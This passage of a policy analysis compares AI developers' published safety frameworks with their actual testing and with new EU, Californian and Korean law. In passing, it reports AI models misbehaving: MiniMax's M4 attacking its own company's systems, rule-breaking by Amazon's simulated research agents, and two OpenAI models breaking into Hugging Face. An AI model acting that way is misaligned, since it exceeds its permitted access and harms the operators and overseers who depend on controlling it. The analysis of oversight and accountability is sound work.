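Mistral continues to train general-purpose models, and the institute assessed its Large 3. Mistral might say that it trails the leaders, and a European company's place in the index doesn't prove that it is at the frontier, because the institute includes at least one developer from each of three continents. But Mistral sells to customers for whom mistakes can be very serious. On 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit, it announced a partnership there with Helsing, which makes strike drones. Defence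 now brings in 10–15% of Mistral's revenue.

In May 2026 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said of military customers that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". He argued that a defence ministry has more right to make those decisions than a supplier. Whatever its merits for weapons, that argument doesn't apply to the Seoul commitments, because only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it, and the developer promised to decide whether to release it.

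### 01.AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Inflection AI

The other three have a much stronger case that they are no longer near the frontier, though none seems to have publicly given this as its reason for having no framework.

- 01.AI signed the Chinese commitments under its registered name, Beijing Zero One Everything. Its founder, Kai-fu Lee, said in early 2025 that it would stop training the very largest models and concentrate on smaller ones and on business applications. That was around the time it joined the Seoul commitments.
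- The Technology Innovation Institute has kept releasing its Falcon family of open models. Those it released in 2025 had at most 34 billion parameters, against 753 billion for GLM-5.3.
- Inflection AI lost its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, two months before it signed in Seoul. It then turned to software for businesses.

None of the three appears in the 2026 AI Safety Index, which covers companies chosen partly by how their models rank. Their absence is only weak evidence about their current work, since MiniMax isn't in the index either.

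A company that has stopped training frontier models poses little of the risk the pledge addressed, so these three omissions matter far less than those of Z.ai and MiniMax. These three would also have been the easiest to fix, with the kind of short policy METR proposed in 2023 for developers behind the frontier.

### Reasons given and reasons guessed

None of the six appears to have explained publicly why it published no framework. Zhipu AI came closest when it told the Future of Life Institute why it wouldn't release its plan for controlling artificial general intelligence. It said in 2025 that its models had not reached that level, and in 2026 that the field was developing rapidly and the solutions were still uncertain.

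Neither reason would justify withholding a safety framework. A framework is useful because the company writes it before a model becomes dangerous. Uncertainty is not a reason to wait either, because the pledge lets companies revise their approach, as the leading labs have done.

Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, has also argued that security in AI comes from openness, not barriers. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, notes that Tang made this argument while Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. Tang's view may help explain why the company dislikes permanent restrictions. But it is not an argument against publishing a policy, since doing so is itself a form of openness and a framework can cover open releases as well as closed ones, as Meta's does.

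Singer suggests that the Chinese commitments leave out red lines because the government wants AI to boost the economy and doesn't want to appear to be overregulating technology again. That is plausible, but it concerns the wording of the Chinese pledge, not Zhipu AI's failure to keep its Seoul commitment. The AI Safety Index's experts criticised Z.ai for leaving the most serious risks to government guidance, which one called "complete passivity". Their criticism describes the company's attitude but does little to explain it.

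Nationality can't be the whole explanation. Eight of the twenty signatories, counting IBM and Samsung, had no framework for frontier models in late 2025, and only three of the eight were Chinese. The others were American, French, Emirati and South Korean. But all three Chinese signatories failed to publish, compared with five of the other seventeen. Three companies are too few to show much, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company that never signed in Seoul, has now done what they promised to do. Around the start of December 2026, it published a policy for managing systemic risks, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

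## Why the outcomes differed, and whether practice followed form

Among the five smaller signatories examined here, a company's safety framework, or lack of one, was a poor guide to what the company did. G42's framework has every element of the common template, but the company has published no test of any model against it. Zhipu AI never published a framework but delayed a release because of its own test results. Only Amazon has both a framework close to the template and detailed test results to go with it.

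The table sets METR's December 2025 count of template elements beside the best public evidence of practice.

| Company | Template elements (of nine) | Best public evidence of practice on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 9 | Committees, an approval process and a model repository, but no test results |
| Amazon | 8 | Results for two models in all three of its risk areas, with outside evaluators |
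| Naver | 5 | None; its published tests concern harmful content |
| Cohere | 4 | None; one set of content-safety scores in 2025 |
| Zhipu AI | No framework | Cyber scores for GLM-5.3, and a delay of about two weeks in releasing its weights |

The five companies' ranking by template elements has almost no correlation (about −0.1) with their ranking by evidence of testing, in which G42, Naver and Cohere tie for last. Moving G42 up to third for its committees makes the correlation slightly positive. The figure deserves little weight because its sign changes so easily, but fuller documents clearly did not consistently come with more evidence of testing.

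Amazon's choice of thresholds did affect which findings had consequences, even if it would have tested its models anyway. It tested for the three dangers its framework names and judged the results against its own thresholds. Rule-breaking by its simulated research agents fell outside those thresholds, so it had no consequences.

Five companies are too few to separate one cause from another. Outsiders also see practice only when a company publishes it, so a company that publishes more looks better than one that does the same work but publishes less. Amazon is also rich enough to pay for an uplift study with nearly 800 participants regardless of its framework.

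Money doesn't fully explain why the outcomes differed. Running a public benchmark costs very little compared with training a model, and G42 and Naver could easily afford it. Zhipu AI, which has far less revenue than Naver, published its cyber scores.

### Four possible explanations

The lack of a frontier model may explain the outcomes at Inflection AI and 01.AI, but the five show the opposite pattern. Zhipu AI published nothing, though its GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model of its day, while G42, which has named no frontier model of its own, wrote the fullest framework.

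The strength of a company's models explains testing much better. Amazon and Zhipu AI probably have the most capable models of the five, and they are the two with test results to show. MiniMax also fits. It had no published framework when it disclosed that M4 had attacked the company's systems, but it still restricted some of the model's abilities. Staff who see a model attack systems have a reason to act whether or not the company has a policy.

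Outside advice may also help explain why the outcomes differed. METR's help probably made it easier for Amazon and G42 to write their frameworks, and it accounts for much of what the two documents have in common. It does less to explain who published, since Naver finished first, apparently without METR, and since July 2025 Zhipu AI has had a Chinese framework that it could adapt for free. At Amazon the advice carried over into practice, because METR later assessed the company's tests of automated research. Nothing public suggests that METR or SaferAI has done the same for G42.

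Publishing a safety framework may also have helped companies win over customers and governments. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, backed by security assurances to the American and Emirati governments, so G42 had good reason to appear trustworthy to the US government. Cohere cited its framework when it announced a defence partnership. Zhipu AI had less to gain abroad, because the US Commerce Department put it on an export blacklist in January 2025, weeks before the deadline. This evidence is circumstantial, and Mistral doesn't fit the explanation well, because it published no framework even though its home government hosted the Paris summit.

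Finally, missing the deadline carried no penalty for any signatory. That can't explain why some published and others didn't, but it does help explain why so little action followed. Naver could drop its quarterly tests, and Cohere could release Command A+ without prominent safety scores, and neither risked more than criticism.

Legal deadlines seem to have had more effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. The fuller frameworks weren't always stricter, since the institute also found that all of these companies except xAI had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own.

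Advice and the hope of reward therefore seem to explain the documents best. How capable the models were seems to explain the testing, and nobody made the companies connect the documents to the testing.

### Decoupling, and the case against it

Organisational sociologists call a gap between official structure and daily work "decoupling". In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt a structure because the people they depend on expect it, whether or not it helps with the work. A factory might set up a safety committee to satisfy its insurer and then run its machines as before. When the expected structure would interfere with the work, they argued, organisations keep the two separate, avoid close inspection and rely on everyone's good faith.

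Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) asks why organisations in the same field come to look alike. It attributes the similarity to pressure from governments and other powerful bodies, imitation when organisations are unsure what to do, and norms that professionals carry from one organisation to another. All three were present after Seoul. Two governments had asked for the documents, Naver took a testing schedule from Google DeepMind, and METR advised several companies at once. A company can yield to all three pressures without changing how it builds models.

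Naver comes closest to the textbook case of a company adopting a policy without following it. It promised quarterly tests but published no results, though it may have run the tests in private. It later dropped them without saying so.

It is harder to tell whether G42 decoupled its policy from its practice. Its approval process and model repository suggest that some daily work changed, and a company that wanted to avoid inspection would be unlikely to promise a yearly outside review. If G42 has carried out that review and publishes the result, the case for decoupling becomes much weaker. Amazon fits the theory badly because it invited outsiders in and published findings that embarrassed it. Cohere's framework mostly describes things it was already doing, so it had little to decouple.

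xAI, which is not one of the five, is a clearer example. In its November 2025 table, the Future of Life Institute listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's own account. By the following summer, the institute could find no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

The opposing view is that publishing a promise changes a company, because the people who run the tests, write the next report and answer questions about the last one acquire budgets and habits. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for instance, answers many questions, including some on security and risk classification, by pointing to the company's framework. That makes the framework awkward to abandon. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that current frameworks may work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a way for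 outsiders to hold them to account. If so, even a vague framework could be improving a company's practice in ways outsiders can't see.

The two views predict different changes over time. If promises build routines, a company's later disclosures should be fuller than its early ones. Amazon's report on Nova 2 Lite was fuller than its report on Premier. But Cohere disclosed less about Command A+ than about Command A, and Naver promised less testing in its second framework than in its first. So far, each view fits some of the companies.

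### The White House commitments of 2023

An earlier pledge gives a rough picture of Amazon and Cohere before they wrote their frameworks. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as red-teaming, model weight security and public reporting. Amazon signed in July 2023 and Cohere in September 2023. G42, Naver and Zhipu AI did not sign.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the signatories had kept their word by breaking the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

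The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

| | Amazon | Cohere | Average of the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 indicators | 67% | 43% | 53% |
| Leaving out the four on watermarking and provenance | 62% | 35% | 47% |
| Protecting model weights (three indicators) | 33% | 0% | 17% |

The second row, calculated from the published scores, is the fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues gave companies full marks on watermarking images and audio even if they made no models that produce either, and Cohere's models produced only text. Amazon's 33% in the last row also follows from the scores, since the study lists which companies got zero and which got two out of three. (The study gives the average for that row as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the company scores fit the lower figure.)

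Amazon was thus well ahead of Cohere before either company had published a safety framework, which counts against the idea that a better document produced better practice. More likely, whatever made Amazon more thorough in 2024 also shaped the document it wrote in 2025. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Amazon, which averaged 74%, and the other ten companies, which averaged 41%. The Forum may have helped its members comply, or companies that were already careful may have been more likely to join.

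The scores on model weights suggest a different effect, that writing a framework prompted Amazon to describe protections it already had. At the end of 2024 Amazon had publicly shown only one of the three protections in the White House text. Six weeks later it published a framework whose security measures earned the best score of any company in SaferAI's study. Amazon can't have built all of those measures in six weeks, so it had probably been protecting its models for some time.

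Amazon's testing also shows signs of change. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming across all the dangers listed in the commitments. Amazon's first detailed results on weapons, cyberattacks and automated research came out in July 2025, five months after its framework. This fits the view that promises change what companies do, though Amazon's models were also becoming more capable, which may also explain the change.

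Because most of the White House commitments didn't require disclosure, a company could have kept one and still scored zero. Wang and colleagues accept this but warn that a public pledge can create an illusion of action when nothing has changed. They suggest that companies report on each commitment six months after making it. If the Seoul text had included such a rule, the first reports would have come out in November 2024, when most of the original signatories still had no framework.

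### Third-party compliance reviews

An outside reviewer could settle much of this. Homewood and colleagues propose third-party compliance reviews, in which an independent body checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. They leave the question of whether the framework is any good to separate "adequacy reviews". They name Anthropic and G42 as the companies that have committed to compliance reviews.

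They expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because research on auditing finds that employees tend to work better when they expect an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers. A review would also reassure competitors, which matters because some companies define acceptable risk by what their rivals have released.

The main drawbacks are cost and security. A reviewer may see details that would help someone steal a model, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Some costs are the same however small the company is, so a developer like Cohere would feel them more than Amazon. To allow for this, the proposal comes in three sizes:

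| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, with a firm that evaluates AI models | The same, with subject experts |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical systems and how procedures work in practice |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
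| If the company falls short | It carries on as planned | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Occasional | Yearly | Yearly |

The minimalist version would be nearly useless for detecting decoupling, because a decoupled company keeps its organisation charts and written policies in good order. To find out whether G42 follows its framework, a reviewer would need to pick a model from its repository and trace the model's tests through to the committee's decision. A reviewer doing the same at Amazon would probably have found that filters were running during some of the Premier tests, which METR noticed only in the part it examined.

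Reviews of this kind also depend on what a company has promised. Cohere could pass one by showing that each model was no worse than the last, and Zhipu AI has no framework to check. Under *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill drafted in July 2026, licensed outside bodies would judge whether a very large developer's framework is adequate. This would address weak promises as well as broken ones.

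### What the law now requires

Since the Paris summit, laws in Europe, California and South Korea have begun to make parts of the Seoul promise compulsory. They cover the five companies very unevenly.

#### The European Union

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon and Cohere as signatories of the EU's voluntary code, but not G42, Naver or Zhipu AI. Any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must comply with the AI Act whether or not it signs the code, but signing is a simpler way to prove compliance.

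The code's safety chapter requires developers to give the EU's AI Office a framework, but it applies only to the few with the most advanced models. Cohere may therefore have taken on no new duties about severe risks by signing the code, unless one of its models is advanced enough for the chapter to apply.

For companies within its scope, the chapter is much more specific than the Seoul pledge about who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The framework must describe who has each responsibility, and those people must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is the strongest support for the view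 that promises create routines, although in this case the promise is also a legal duty.

The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, it can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, impose fines and have a model withdrawn. But it still has to find out when something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

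#### California

*California SB 53* (2025) comes closer to the original promise, because it requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework or a materially false statement about following it.

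The full duties apply to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Amazon easily passes the revenue test, but it doesn't appear to have published how much computation it used to train its Nova or Ergo models. Cohere and Zhipu AI probably earned too little in 2025. G42 and Naver have enough revenue but may never have trained a model with that much computation. The law might therefore fully bind only Amazon, and not the company whose model had the most worrying published scores. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's text that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

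If Amazon is covered, the law fills several gaps in its framework:

- Amazon would have to publish a summary of its test results no later than the day it releases a new frontier model, not months afterwards as it did with Premier.
- It would have to manage catastrophic risks from using its own models internally and send the state regular summaries, normally every three months. Its framework withholds a dangerous model only from deployment.
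- It could not dismiss dangerous information merely because a rival's chatbot already gives it out. The law excludes information that people can get elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". Amazon's own thresholds compare a model with any publicly available tool.

A company that materially changes its framework must also publish its reasons within 30 days. Under that rule, Naver would have had to explain why it removed loss of control from its framework.

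Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A $1 million fine is trivial for Amazon, and a lawsuit that forced it to produce internal records might deter it more.

California largely made existing practice compulsory. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, finds that American states have passed modest AI laws modelled on what the industry already does, while stricter bills have failed. So the voluntary frameworks mattered even where companies ignored them, because they gave legislators something to copy. They may also have limited how much legislators asked for.

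#### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, matters most for Naver and Samsung. It requires developers of very large AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to report to the science ministry. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and Naver's models are very likely below it. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, around $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

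The Act has still affected Naver's framework, but it has hardly brought it closer to the Seoul pledge. The 2026 revision added the law's list of high-impact uses and dropped loss of control. Naver rewrote a document it had produced for a voluntary pledge when a government with legal powers asked for a different kind, which fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of how organisations respond to government pressure.

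### The pledges of autumn 2026

None of the five companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its six signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All six already had safety frameworks. The accord asks for internal controls and independent audits. Duball took it as a sign that the United States would stay with self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

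Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the chief executives agreed on the accord's text, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The accord sets no penalties and no timeline, so Amazon's absence probably makes little practical difference. It does show that a signature is weak evidence of a company's practice, since Amazon has published far more test results than most of the companies that have signed pledges.

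Cohere was the only one of the five to sign the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Canada as a signatory but not the United States, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea or China, so Cohere was also the only one of the five whose home government signed. The two signatures may be connected, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed and their home government did not. Mistral also signed, 21 months after it missed the Seoul deadline.

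The declaration lists the Seoul commitments among the work it builds on and repeats some of them. Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They also acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards from open-weight models. When Cohere signed, Command A+ had been available to download for nearly six months, still without prominent safety scores.
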